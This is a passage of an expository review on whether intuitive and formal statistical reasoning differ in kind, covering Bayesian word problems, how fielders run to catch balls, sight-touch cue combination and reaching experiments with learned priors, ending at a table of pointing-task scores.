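# Intuitive and Formal Statistical Reasoning: Whether They Differ in Kind

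## What intuitive and formal statistical reasoning are

Intuitive statistical reasoning means using the statistical structure of the world to perceive, move or judge quickly, without working through stated rules. Someone does this when they feel for the light switch in a dark hotel room at the height where switches usually are. Formal statistical reasoning means working out an answer from stated numbers or symbols by the explicit rules of probability and statistics, as a student does in an exam. Psychologists have studied both for more than half a century, largely in separate fields, and have reached nearly opposite conclusions about how good people are at statistics.

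Sirota, Vallée-Tourangeau and colleagues write in *On Bayesian problem-solving* (2015), "People are profoundly Bayesians, but they fail to solve Bayesian word problems." A Bayesian here is someone who revises beliefs on new evidence as Bayes' theorem requires. Models built on that theorem describe much of how people see, move, remember and understand language. People can catch a ball after a few noisy glimpses of its flight, yet most fail short written problems whose arithmetic is far simpler than anything in those models.

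In *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions*, Schulze and Hertwig (2021) compare two well-known, conflicting conclusions about people's statistical intuitions. Peterson and Beach concluded in their 1967 review, "Man as an intuitive statistician", that probability theory could be the basis for models of human inference across a wide range of tasks. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman wrote that people's intuitive probability judgments were unlikely even to be coherent, meaning consistent with one another under the laws of probability.

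Sirota and colleagues think the paradox comes from using "Bayesian inference" to name two sorts of process. In perception and movement, people calculate implicitly, mostly with probabilities they have learned from experience. In word problems, they calculate explicitly, with probabilities they read off a page. They add that these pairings are only typical, since people can also calculate deliberately with what they have learned from experience. The distinction is a sensible start, but it combines where the information came from, what form it takes, how the person processes it and whether she can report it. These features could vary independently, and whether the two abilities differ in kind depends on which feature one means.

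Kahneman and Tversky (1982), in *On the study of statistical intuitions*, call a judgment intuitive if a person reaches it informally, without analytic methods or deliberate calculation. They give the example of psychologists, most of whom choose their sample sizes intuitively but test their results with formulas. The distinction is therefore between ways of reaching a judgment, and the same researcher can use both. This report uses "intuitive" slightly more broadly to include perception and movement, where people may make no judgment that they would recognise as one.

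### Bayes' theorem on a worked example

The theorem goes back to the British cleric Thomas Bayes, whose essay on the subject appeared after his death. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives a form equivalent to this:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / [P(H) × P(E given H) + P(not H) × P(E given not H)]

Bayes' theorem follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of H given E is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of E. Since E can occur only with H or without it, the probability of E is the sum of the probabilities of those two cases.

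*Mental Models and Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2024) uses a medical example adapted from Kahneman and Tversky. A disease affects 15% of the population. A test for it is right 80% of the time for both ill and well people, so 20% of well people test positive. How likely is someone who tests positive to be ill?

The probability of being ill and testing positive is 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12. The probability of being well and testing positive is 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17. The probability that someone who tests positive is ill is therefore 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17) = 0.12 / 0.29, or about 41%. Counting people gives the same result. Of 100 people, 15 are ill and 12 of those test positive; 85 are well and 17 of those test positive. So 12 of the 29 people who test positive are ill.

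The *prior* is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, here 15%. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, here 80%. The calculation also requires the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false, here 20%. The *posterior* is the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence, here 41%. The *base rate* is how common the disease is in the population. It equals the prior in this example only because nothing else is known about the patient. If she had come in with symptoms, her prior would be higher, but the base rate would still be 15%.

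The theorem can also be written in odds, which separates the base rate from the evidence. The odds of illness start at 15 to 85. A positive result is four times as likely from an ill person as from a well one (0.80 / 0.20), so it multiplies the odds by four, to 60 to 85, which is again a probability of 41%. The factor of four stays the same wherever doctors use the test, as long as its accuracy does, but the starting odds vary with the population. Sirota and colleagues imagine an experienced British physician who moves to Nigeria. The base rates she has learned from experience may be wrong for her new patients, and a table of local figures would serve her better, provided she can combine them with what she sees in the patient.

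The usual wrong answer to the problem is 80%. It leaves out the base rate altogether, an extreme case of what psychologists call base-rate neglect. This figure is the probability of a positive result if she is ill, and it would also be the correct answer to the original question if half the population were ill.

The same theorem applies when nobody writes down any numbers. Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, describe someone looking for a cat that has fled its bath into the garden. The cat often hides in the bushes far from the pond, which supplies a prior over its location. A faint meow supplies a likelihood, because hearing it is more probable if the cat is in some places than in others. The best guess about where to look combines the two, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable.

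### What makes knowledge explicit

The cat's owner may or may not be able to say that the cat prefers the bushes. Dienes and Perner (1998), in *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, give the most careful account of this difference. They start with an example from ordinary speech: calling a man a bachelor conveys that he is unmarried without saying so. They propose that, similarly, a person knows a fact explicitly if some internal state has the function of indicating just that fact. A fact is implicit if it must hold for the explicit part to be knowledge, but no internal state indicates it.

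Knowledge can then be explicit to different degrees. Suppose someone knows that the animal in front of her is a cat. At the least explicit level, she represents only a property, something like "cat". At more explicit levels, she also represents a particular animal, that it has the property, and that this is currently a fact about the world. These are all parts of the content of her knowledge. Next she can represent her attitude to that content, that she knows it rather than guesses it, and finally herself as the one who knows it. Dienes and Perner argue that this order is roughly fixed, and that nobody can represent that she knows something without also representing it as a fact.

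They apply this to the difference between knowing a rule and having a procedure. A system could store the statement that all humans are mortal and consult it when needed, or it could add "mortal" to its record of every human it meets. The procedure is fast, but it is general only because the system applies it every time, and nothing in the system represents the rule as true. Such a system cannot consider the rule without applying it, or check whether it is correct. A hand that drifts towards the side where targets usually appear could work the same way, with the frequency of targets built into the movement and represented nowhere else.

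Speech requires more than procedural knowledge. To report something, a speaker has to pick out a subject and say something about it. A listener cannot assume that every sentence is true, so she needs a way to distinguish facts from what is still open. Word problems require the same ability, since the reader must suppose, for example, a population in which 15% are ill and reason within that supposition. On Dienes and Perner's account, then, statistical knowledge that exists only as a procedure would not help with a written problem, however good the procedure was.

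Jiménez and Cleeremans (1999) objected that Dienes and Perner's theory leaves implicit knowledge inert, because it attributes every observable effect to some representation that is at least minimally explicit. Another commentary, *What's really doing the work here?* (1999), argues that much of the theory's force comes from assuming that being conscious of something involves being able to think about one's own state of knowing it. Both objections matter for a theory of the mind, but they matter less for sorting evidence, where it is enough to define implicit knowledge as knowledge that guides a person's behaviour but that the person cannot report.

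### Four meanings of "different in kind"

The two abilities might be used to answer different questions. *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action* (Maloney and Zhang, 2010) describes an observer who receives sensory information and chooses an action, which brings a gain or loss that depends on the state of the world. A person reaching for an object needs a good place to aim, and may never have to work out the kind of probability that a written problem requires.

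One can test for this by changing the inputs one at a time. With the same 80% test, the posterior is 17% if the disease affects 5% of people, 41% at 15%, and 80% at 50%. A person who answers 80% every time is reporting the accuracy of the test. If the same person's reaching or searching shifts as a target becomes rarer, the two abilities are tracking different quantities. If the person's answers and actions both shift by about the right amount with every input, that counts against such a difference. A shift that is in the right direction but too small is harder to interpret, because the person could be computing the right quantity roughly.

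Two people can use different processes to reach the same answer, such as a 41% chance that someone who tests positive is ill. One multiplies and divides, while the other recalls people who tested positive and notes what share of them were ill. *Probabilistic Biases Meet the Bayesian Brain* outlines a proposal similar to the second process, in which the brain never calculates with probabilities but approximates the result by drawing samples from memory or mental simulation. Sampling should produce a pattern of errors that mistakes in multiplication don't. Someone who recalls five positive cases can only answer 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, and her answer will change from one occasion to the next even if it is right on average.

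An even simpler route involves no inference. In a game of finding hidden targets, a player could learn by trial and error how far to trust the visible cue in each situation, and store the results in a look-up table. Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, proposed transfer criteria to detect this. As Kiryakova and colleagues explain, the player first learns where targets tend to be, using fairly clear cues, and then sees a much blurrier one. If she stores the prior and the likelihood separately, she should rely more on the prior immediately, without feedback. If she relies on a look-up table, she would need practice first, because the table has no entry for the new cue.

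Passing such a test is evidence of something like Bayesian combination, but a crude rule ("trust blurry cues less") would also move her in the right direction, so the size of the shift matters too. Lin, Do and colleagues (2024) built a measure of it in *Are we really Bayesian?*, using pairings of priors and likelihoods that participants had not seen in training. If intuitive and formal reasoning use different processes, they would differ in their patterns of error or in their success with new combinations. Similar results on both would be evidence against a difference in process.

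Intuitive and formal reasoning might use the same process on different representations of the information. "12 of the 15 people who are ill" and "an 80% chance of a positive result if ill" carry overlapping information, but the first preserves the base rate. Psychologists call such nested counts natural frequencies. Schulze and Hertwig draw a broader contrast between description, where a person gets a symbolic summary of the situation, and experience, where she learns its statistics by dealing with it, often one case at a time.

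One way to test whether representation explains the gap is to give people the same problem in both forms and see whether the gap closes when the form is the same. The result can be hard to interpret, because turning percentages into counts also removes most of the arithmetic, leaving one only to add 12 and 17 and divide. People might then do better because the calculation is easier, or because they see for the first time how the groups fit inside one another. Sirota and colleagues similarly distinguish building a picture of the problem from producing the solution, and suspect that wording which makes the groups visible helps more than the number format does.

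*A difference in access.* The knowledge might be unavailable for report or for use in other tasks. Evidence for this would be a person whose movements follow a frequency that she cannot state and does not use when a bet or a written question calls for it. If she can state it and use it in those tasks, the difference is not one of access. Dienes and Perner caution that a correct answer to a direct question does not prove that the knowledge was explicit, because participants like to be helpful and may guess, and implicit knowledge can steer the guess. Access is the mildest of the four differences, since intuitive and formal reasoning could still use exactly the same computation.

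### Why a gap in accuracy is not enough

Suppose four people find the cat quickly but fail the disease problem. The first gave the test's accuracy instead of the posterior probability. The second relied on a memory of five patients, four of whom were ill. The third would have solved the problem if the figures had been counts of people. The fourth judges such cases well after years on a ward but cannot apply that skill to a written problem. Their scores are identical, but each person illustrates a different one of the four meanings. A fifth person who understood the problem but made a mistake in the division would not show a difference in kind.

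High accuracy also leaves open how an observer reached a judgment. Maloney and Mamassian showed that a process bearing little resemblance to Bayesian calculation can combine perceptual cues almost perfectly. Maloney and Zhang therefore distinguish between using Bayesian theory as a benchmark for how well anyone could do with the available information and using it to describe what goes on in the observer. An observer who meets the benchmark may still not be doing Bayesian calculation.

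The tasks also differ in ways that have little to do with the mind. A person in a movement experiment may practise for hundreds of trials before the measurements that count, while a reader usually gets a word problem once. Lejarraga and Hertwig, who reviewed the methods of both traditions, suggest that the verdict on human judgment may have changed because researchers in the later tradition largely took learning out of the tasks. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, point instead to the symbols, which they consider too recent an invention for people to have evolved to reason with them automatically. Either could produce a large gap in scores. Kahneman and Tversky also noted that people may accept a rule and still not apply it, so a wrong answer does not show that the person lacks the rule.

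## Catching a ball: what catchers do and what they can say

Catching is the usual example of a skill that people have but cannot explain. McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, found that skilled fielders had set off in the right direction within 0.84 seconds of the ball's launch on 74% of catches. By then, a ball that will land 5 m in front of the fielder has followed almost the same path as one that will land 5 m behind. Fielders may be following a simple rule about what they see rather than making a rapid inference about where the ball will land, in which case catching might not involve statistics at all.

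### The angle of gaze

Suppose a ball comes straight towards someone who stands still and follows it with her eyes. Her angle of gaze is the angle between her line of sight and the horizontal. If the ball is going to reach her eye, this angle grows throughout the flight, although many people assume that it shrinks once the ball starts to fall.

Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, explain why a catcher's gaze must keep rising if the ball is to reach her eye. Gravity keeps speeding up the ball's fall, and air resistance keeps slowing its approach. Once the ball drops below her current line of sight, it can therefore only drop further below it, and it will land in front of her. A ball that reaches her eye never drops below her line of sight.

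Without air resistance the mathematics is short. Let the ball start at eye height, stay in the air for T seconds and approach at a steady horizontal speed v. After t seconds its height above her eye is (g/2) × t × (T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If she is standing where it comes down, its horizontal distance from her is v × (T − t). The tangent of her angle of gaze is the height divided by the distance, and T − t cancels:

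tan(angle of gaze) = g × t / (2v)

So the tangent grows at a constant rate. The angle grows more and more slowly, because at steeper angles the same increase in the tangent takes a smaller increase in the angle. Chapman published this result in *Catching a baseball* (1968) and showed that for a ball in such a flight, the tangent grows at a constant rate only if the stationary observer is where the ball lands.

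Here are the angles for a ball that travels 45 m in 3 seconds, for people standing at the landing place, 5 m beyond it and 5 m short of it.

| Where the ball comes down | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 2.5 s | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At her eye | 18° | 33° | 39° | 44° |
| 5 m in front of her | 16° | 26° | 26° | 0° |
| 5 m behind her | 21° | 44° | 68° | 90°, as it passes over her |

The ball is at its highest after 1.5 seconds, but the angle of gaze has no peak or kink at that moment in any of the three cases.

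### Running to the ball

A fielder who starts in the wrong place can move so that the tangent of his gaze angle rises at a constant rate. McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled catchers, most of them cricketers, as a bowling machine 45 m away fired about 50 balls at each. The balls came down as much as 10 m in front of or behind the fielder. He typically waited about half a second, then accelerated until this tangent was rising steadily, and adjusted his speed to keep it that way. When running forward, he sped up if the rise began to slow and slowed down if it began to quicken. When running backward, he did the opposite. In a sample of 42 catches, the tangent departed reliably from a steady rise in only three.

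The rule works because there are only two ways to miss a ball that comes straight at you. If it drops in front, the angle of gaze falls to 0°, and if it goes over your head, the angle reaches 90°. If the tangent of the angle is still rising steadily when the ball arrives, at whatever rate, it is positive and finite, so the angle is between 0° and 90° and the ball is within reach. Chapman had proposed that fielders run at the one constant speed that gets them there on time, but McLeod and Dienes point out that a fielder would need to know where and when the ball will land to choose that speed. Fielders also didn't run at constant speed. They accelerated all the way on long runs, and sped up and then slowed down on short ones.

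The rule also works when air resistance slows the ball, which can reduce the distance a well-hit baseball travels by up to 40%. This is because the fielder responds to the ball's actual motion and does not have to predict it.

McLeod and Dienes also had a fielder run 8 to 10 m for balls that went higher and took about four seconds to come down instead of three. If he had known where they would land, he could have run there and waited. Instead, he ran more slowly and arrived at the same time as the ball. This suggests he did not know the landing place, although McLeod and Dienes accept that a fielder could know it and not use it. They also leave open how the nervous system keeps the tangent steady. It may never compute a tangent, because letting the angle rise and systematically slowing that rise as the angle gets steeper would have the same effect. The rule covers only the run, and McLeod,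 Reed and Dienes note that fielders use a different strategy to move their hands to the ball.

### What catchers can report

Reed and colleagues first asked 18 people, all of whom considered themselves above average at ball games, to imagine a ball thrown from 20 m away and explain how they would know whether to stay put, run forward or run back. Only one mentioned the angle of gaze, a graduate student in physics who tried to derive the answer on the spot. He was wrong about how catchers use the angle, and said that the idea had not occurred to him until the experiment.

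Some of the others credited their skill to experience but could not say what experience had taught them. The rest said that they watched for the highest point of the ball's flight, usually adding that they were in the right place if that point was halfway between them and the thrower. They cannot be doing this, because fielders start running before the ball reaches its highest point, nothing in their view marks when it does, and air resistance makes real flights lopsided.

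People might overlook a cue and still describe it well once somebody points it out, so in a second experiment Reed and colleagues explained the angle of gaze to 24 students, using a rising rocket and a descending parachutist as examples. The students then described how the angle would change for a ball thrown from 8 m away on five different flights, from one that fell short to one that flew overhead. Average accuracy ranged from 98% down to 28% for the ball caught in front of the eye. Most students thought their gaze would go up and then down for that ball. They were about as confident of this as of their correct answers, and the skilled players among them did no better than the rest. The reported agreement among the three judges who marked the descriptions was low (0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

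Even the correct answers may not come from experience of catching. Someone who believes that her gaze rises and falls with the ball will be right about balls that fall short, and she obviously has to look up at a ball directly overhead. Her theory gives the wrong answer only for the ball that she could catch at eye level. If she takes all five answers from this theory, it makes sense that she is equally sure of them all.

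Reed and colleagues then made the question as easy as they could. Nine students chose from seven descriptions of how their gaze might move, first after imagining the flights and again straight after trying to catch real balls while attending to their gaze. For balls caught in front of the face, mean accuracy was 0.44 before catching and 0.53 just after, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers also filmed the catches, and in each student's catch closest to eye level, the gaze rose throughout. Only one student picked the correct description of that catch. Six said that their gaze had gone up and then stayed constant, and two said that it had dropped sharply at the last moment.

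"Up and then constant" is not a large error, since the angle rises slowly at the end. Reed and colleagues reply that catchers in an earlier study had controlled the change at much steeper angles, so people must be able to detect it. But a control system could detect a change that the person does not notice, which is the possibility the experiment is about. The two students who reported a drop are more striking cases, but two is a small sample.

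A sceptic could also say that catchers use some other cue, which they know about but were not asked to describe. Reed and colleagues did not test whether these students followed the gaze rule when they ran. They relied on earlier films of other people, in which the rule accounted for 99% of the variance. They argue that any alternative cue would have to be closely related to the angle of gaze, so anyone who knew it consciously could work out what the angle does. This argument seems a little hasty, because working that out takes some geometry, which the students' answers suggest is hard. A catcher might know how a catchable ball looks in the air and still be unable to describe what the angle does.

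Still, most people cannot correctly describe a pattern that their own running produces, which is good evidence for a difference in access. Reed and colleagues suppose that the rule is built into the strengths of connections between neurons and isn't stated anywhere, which would make it a procedure of the sort that Dienes and Perner describe. They also suggest that this lack of access is useful, because a catcher who acted on the common theory, and ran so that her gaze went up and then down, would never catch the ball.

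*Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* disputes the common view that skill is independent of factual knowledge, and catchers can state some relevant facts. For example, adults tell children to keep their eyes on the ball. But people can't say how their running speed depends on what they see.

### Throwing, predicting and drawing

Throwing has a similar gap. Krist, Fieberg and Wilkening (1993), in *Intuitive physics in action and judgment*, compared the speeds people gave a ball with what they said about those speeds. According to Reed and colleagues' summary, people varied the speed appropriately to get the ball onto different paths but could not report what the differences in speed should be. Kim and Spelke (1999) cite the same work, along with Piaget's, as evidence that children as young as five may propel an object correctly and then give a wrong account of what guided them.

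Physical knowledge does not divide neatly between body and mind. People's perceptual knowledge of moving objects is also far from perfect (Hecht and Bertamini, 2000), and people can do well without moving much. *Consistent physics underlying ballistic motion prediction* describes biases in three tasks that rest on the same physical principles, two in which people predicted an object's motion and one in which they drew its path. Real physics, applied under uncertainty, could explain the errors in both prediction tasks, but the drawings had biases of their own. *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* observes that studies which find poor physical knowledge tend to ask for drawings or explanations. If this is right, the important division may be between anticipating an event and describing it, and a good deal of accurate knowledge is available for judgment as well as for movement.

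### Whether catching is statistical

The gaze rule contains no probabilities. A fielder who follows it does not need to know how often balls land in different places, and she would respond to the same flight in the same way even if every earlier ball had fallen short. In Bayesian terms, she has no prior. She relies on a geometrical relation that holds for practically every flight, common or rare, so on this reading catching is not statistical.

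The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer uses catching as a prominent example to support this kind of view. In 2009, he and Henry Brighton argued that wind, spin and air resistance make a ball's flight too complicated to model precisely, and that people do better with rules of thumb that use a few robust cues. *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) quotes his version of the rule, which is to run so that the angle of gaze stays constant. McLeod and Dienes had already considered that version and found it inadequate. A fielder who keeps the angle constant while the ball is still climbing has to back away at first, even if the ball is going to land in front of her. Letting the angle rise avoids this problem, and the corrected rule is just as much a rule of thumb.

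People could still use statistics to learn the rule. A child who stands still and watches balls can see that the tangent's rise almost always slows when the ball will land in front of her and quickens when it will land behind, though McLeod and Dienes do not claim that watching is enough to learn this. McLeod and Maass (2003), whose work Reed and colleagues describe, built a simulated neural network that used the changing angle of gaze to set a running acceleration. They bred each generation from the versions that had got closest to the ball. After about 50 generations, the network produced running that made the gaze angle rise at a decreasing rate, as it does when people run to catch. Selection for success can therefore produce the rule without any calculation of probabilities during the catch.

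Belousov and colleagues think that the rule and the inference are compatible. They simulated a catcher who never knows exactly where the ball is. She holds a probability distribution over its position and speed, which narrows as she observes the ball and widens when she looks away. At each step she plans the run that best balances catching the ball, reducing her uncertainty and saving energy. She carries out the first part of the plan, looks again and makes a new one. Engineers call this optimal control under uncertainty. Belousov and colleagues gave her roughly human, if generous, physical limits by fitting her running to Usain Bolt's sprint data and to world records for running backwards.

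They then simulated a ball that flew 15 m in 3 seconds, with the model catcher starting about 6 m from where it would land. The tangent of the catcher's gaze angle rose steadily, as the gaze rule requires. Its path also satisfied the other main rules proposed for catching, about as precisely as human paths do. Yet Rothkopf, who helped to build the model, and Hayhoe point out in *Computational elements of natural vision* (2025) that it neither measures nor represents any of the angles in those rules. When the ball was too far overhead to reach by running backwards, the catcher turned away, sprinted and turned round again, and none of the rules described what it did.

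This simulation, run without human catchers, mainly showed that someone making the best use of uncertain information would run like someone following the gaze rule, given enough time to watch the ball. That helps explain why the rule is a good one. It also makes the dispute harder to settle, because researchers cannot use films of ordinary catches to tell which method a catcher is using. Rothkopf and Hayhoe suggest studying balls that come from behind and pass over the catcher's head. In the model, the catcher then switches between looking at the ball and looking where she is going.

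### Prediction and gravity

Some fielders do seem to predict. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* recounts an objection by Chodosh and colleagues that real fielders, like the baseball player Willie Mays, look at the ball, work out where it will land, run there at full speed and wait. Reed and colleagues answer that a fielder who is at the right depth but too far to one side can arrive early and wait without breaking the gaze rule. That answer does not cover the best outfielders, who, according to the physicist Peter Brancazio, can turn their backs on the ball and run to the landing point.

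The rule also cannot be all that a fielder knows, because it governs how she changes speed and does not by itself settle whether she can reach the ball in time. In *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) examined whether the rule could also explain how people judge that a ball is catchable, and concluded that people do not base those judgments on it. Prediction matters even more when time is short. An outfielder has about three seconds, so a reaction delay of 0.2 seconds matters little, but a baseball catcher receiving a pitch has only a fraction of a second. Belousov and colleagues cite experiments in which people anticipated where a thrown tennis ball would bounce, and others in which people appeared to use an internal model of gravity to time a catch.

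Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, tested such a model by changing gravity. In their account, a catcher who knows the ball's size can work out its distance from its apparent size. Multiplying that distance by the rate at which her gaze rises gives the ball's upward speed at launch. Twice that speed divided by g is the time until the ball returns to eye height, and from that time she can work out where it will land. If she assumed the Earth's gravity when the true value was 10% higher, she would expect the ball to land about 10% later than it does.

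Eleven people in virtual reality ran towards simulated footballs launched from 40 m away, with gravity set to normal, 10% higher or 10% lower. Their paths changed with gravity in a way that the predictive model reproduced but a model based on the gaze rule did not, even after Aguado and López-Moliner gave the gaze model more adjustable parameters. The best fit came from a blend of about 19% Earth's gravity and 81% simulated gravity. The ball vanished for the last tenth of its flight, and participants pressed a button when they thought it was back at eye height. Their timing errors fitted a weight of about 50% on Earth's gravity.

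This looks more like statistics, because under Bayes' theorem an assumption should count for more when the evidence is poor, as with the cat's faint meow. But running and pressing a button differ in more than the quality of the view, and Aguado and López-Moliner did not vary that quality within one task. The task also involved no air resistance, and the participants never found out whether they had caught the ball. At normal gravity the two models predict nearly the same runs. Aguado and López-Moliner lean towards treating the Earth's gravity as a constraint in a theorist's description of the task rather than as a probability distribution in the catcher's head.

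The running and timing data suggest that catchers use some prediction, at least in altered gravity, but do not establish that they calculate with probabilities. Catchers' reports do not settle this, because a person whose brain updated a probability distribution ten times a second could be just as unable to describe it as a person whose legs followed a simple rule. In any case, Reed and colleagues asked about an angle, not a probability. To find out whether catchers have statistical knowledge they cannot report, an experimenter would have to make balls land more often in some places than in others, check that the catchers' runs shifted towards those places, and then ask them where the balls usually landed.

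## Perception and movement measured against statistical ideals

In a laboratory, unlike on a playing field, researchers can control how often each event happens. They can then calculate how well an ideal observer would do and compare people with that standard. An ideal observer is a model that performs a task as well as the available information allows.

To build an ideal observer, a researcher specifies the possible states of the world and how common each is, how large the errors in the person's senses and movements are, and what each outcome is worth. The ideal observer then picks the action with the highest average payoff, given what it has sensed. This follows statistical decision theory, the framework behind the observer that Maloney and Zhang describe. An ideal observer still makes mistakes because its information is noisy, but no other strategy does better on average. Researchers usually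 measure each participant's own error and include it in the model, so that participants are not penalized for unsteady hands.

### Combining sight and touch

Take someone who looks at a ridge while gripping it between finger and thumb. Sight and touch each give her an estimate of its height. Both are right on average, but their errors vary from one occasion to the next, with a variance of σV² for sight and σH² for touch, and the two errors are unrelated. If she gives sight a weight of w and touch the rest, then:

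combined estimate = w × (seen height) + (1 − w) × (felt height)

variance of the combined estimate = w² × σV² + (1 − w)² × σH²

The variance is lowest where its derivative with respect to w is zero, which is where w × σV² = (1 − w) × σH². Solving for w gives:

w = σH² / (σV² + σH²)

Each sense is therefore weighted in proportion to its reliability, which is one divided by its variance. With these weights, the variance of the combined estimate is σV² × σH² / (σV² + σH²), which is lower than the variance of either sense alone. If the errors follow bell curves and she has no reason to expect one height more than another, this average is also the most probable height under Bayes' theorem.

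Suppose her sight has a standard deviation of 2 mm and her touch 4 mm, so the variances are 4 and 16. Sight gets a weight of 16/20, or 0.8. If the ridge looks 56 mm high and feels 51 mm high, her best estimate is 55 mm, with a variance of 3.2. A plain average of the two would have a variance of 5, which is worse than the 4 she would get from sight alone. If she instead went by sight on 80% of occasions and by touch on the rest, her answers would have the same average as the best estimate, but a variance of at least 6.4. So to show that people combine their senses, an experiment has to find both the right weights and the drop in variability. Ernst (2006) notes that a second sense is also useful as a backup when the first is degraded or missing.

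Ernst and Banks (2002) tested both predictions by having four participants judge which of two bars, which averaged 55 mm in height, was taller. Participants saw each bar as a three-dimensional pattern of dots and felt it through devices that pushed back against the finger and thumb. The researchers made vision less reliable by scattering the dots in depth.

Participants first used one sense at a time. They could reliably tell two bars apart by touch when the heights differed by about 8.5%. The threshold for sight rose from 4% with a clean view to 20% with the noisiest one. According to the formula, these thresholds mean that the weight on sight should fall from about 0.82 to about 0.15 as the view gets worse.

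Next, participants used both senses on a bar whose seen and felt heights secretly differed by up to 6 mm. If a bar that looks 58 mm and feels 52 mm seems as tall as an ordinary bar of 57 mm, the weight on sight is (57 − 52)/(58 − 52), or 0.83. As noise increased, the weights Ernst and Banks measured this way fell about as predicted. Participants were also more precise with both senses than with either alone, by about the predicted amount, which rules out switching between senses.

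The noise changed at random from trial to trial, so participants must have set the weights within the one second that each bar was present. They got no feedback that could have taught them the weights. When Ernst and Banks questioned them afterwards, none had noticed that the seen and felt heights ever differed.

The result also explains an older finding called visual capture. People who held a square while looking at it through a lens that made it seem rectangular generally felt a rectangle. On Ernst and Banks's account, vision dominates touch only when it is much more precise, and in their experiment touch dominated when the view was bad. They did not test large conflicts between the senses, in which people may start to disregard one of them.

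### Learning a prior while reaching

Ernst and Banks's participants did not need a prior, but in *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning* (2004), Körding and Wolpert gave people a new one and tested whether they used it. Ten people reached 20 cm with a finger they could not see, trying to bring a cursor that represented the finger onto a target. On each reach, the computer shifted the cursor to the right by an amount drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 1 cm and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Halfway through each reach, participants saw the cursor for a tenth of a second as a clear dot, a small cloud of dots or a large cloud, or did not see it at all.

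If the shift looks like 2 cm, the true shift is probably smaller. It could be 1.8 cm with an error of 0.2 cm one way, or 2.2 cm with an equal error the other way. Those errors are equally likely, but shifts of 1.8 cm are more common. The best estimate is again a weighted average, with the prior in the role of a second sense:

estimate = [σS² × 1 cm + σP² × (sensed shift)] / (σS² + σP²)

Here σS² is the variance of the sensed shift and σP² is the variance of the prior. Körding and Wolpert used participants' errors to infer how uncertain participants were after each kind of glimpse. The weights and estimates below are calculated from those figures.

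| View halfway | Inferred uncertainty | Weight on the prior | Best estimate when the shift looks like 2 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dot | 0.36 cm | 34% | 1.66 cm |
| Small cloud | 0.67 cm | 64% | 1.36 cm |
| Large cloud | 0.80 cm | 72% | 1.28 cm |
| Nothing | unlimited | 100% | 1 cm, whatever the shift |

Participants relied more on the average shift as the view got worse. With no view at all, they pointed 0.97 cm to the left of the target, almost exactly cancelling the average shift. All of them said afterwards they had not known about the shift. This comes close to the test that research on catching lacks, since people's movements followed a frequency distribution they did not know was there.

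The design also rules out a simple look-up table. Participants saw where the cursor ended up only after a clear dot, so they could not have learned by trial and error how to treat the clouds. If they had learned one response for clear dots and applied it everywhere, the pull towards the average would have been the same for every view. However, unlike Ernst and Banks, Körding and Wolpert did not measure sensory uncertainty separately. They inferred it from the same errors the model was meant to explain, and say that the match with Bayesian theory is therefore qualitative.

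Duffy, Igan and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the data trial by trial in *On Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning* and concluded that participants had not learned the distribution. On trials without a view, the finger's final position depended on the last shift the person had seen, moving about 0.29 cm further for each additional 1 cm of shift. The running average of all shifts seen so far had no detectable effect.

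I think this is too strong a conclusion to draw from the numbers.

By the second half of the experiment, the running average hardly changed, so the analysis was unlikely to detect its influence. If people had copied the last shift, the finger would have moved 1 cm, not 0.29 cm. The figures fit someone who holds an estimate near 1 cm and corrects it by about 30% of each new error. Such a person would track the average without storing the whole distribution.

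Duffy and colleagues also claim that participants responded more to the clouds than to the clear dot, the reverse of the original result. This may depend on how one reads their measure, which is how far the cursor seemed to end up from the target for each centimetre it appeared off course halfway. The values were 0.32 cm for the clear dot and 0.48 cm for the large cloud. Complete correction would give zero, so the larger number seems to mean that people corrected less for the cloud, as Körding and Wolpert reported. Duffy and colleagues say their result also holds in other versions of the analysis, including one based on the finger's final position.

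Körding and Wolpert's follow-up experiment ruled out a running average, which their first experiment had left open as an explanation. Six new participants experienced shifts that clustered around two values 4 cm apart. The average shift was zero, but the responses followed the nonlinear pattern that a two-peaked prior predicts, and the fitted prior's peaks were 4.8 cm apart. However, participants saw the end of every reach and the halfway view was always equally blurred, so they could have learned a look-up table, an explanation that the first experiment excludes.

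### Aiming between a reward and a penalty

Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy published a task in 2003 that attached gains and losses to pointing movements. A person has a fraction of a second to touch a green circle on a screen, which earns 100 points. A red circle overlaps the green one, and touching it loses 100 points in some rounds and 500 in others. A touch in the overlap counts for both. Because fast movements scatter, the person can choose where to aim but not exactly where her finger lands.

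The best aim point depends on how much a participant's touches scatter. A researcher measures how her touches spread around the point she aims at, then simulates that spread at different positions on the screen and calculates the average score at each. *Are perceptuo-motor decisions really more optimal than cognitive decisions?* (Jarvstad, Hahn and colleagues, 2014) gives the chances of hitting each region from four aim points, based on one participant's scatter, and the average scores can be calculated from those chances.

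| Aim point | Red only | Overlap | Green only | Average score, penalty 100 | Average score, penalty 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of green | 2% | 7% | 86% | 84 | 48 |
| Slightly away from red | 0% | 3% | 88% | 88 | 76 |
| Further away | 0% | 1% | 85% | 85 | 81 |
| Furthest away | 0% | 0% | 63% | 63 | 63 |

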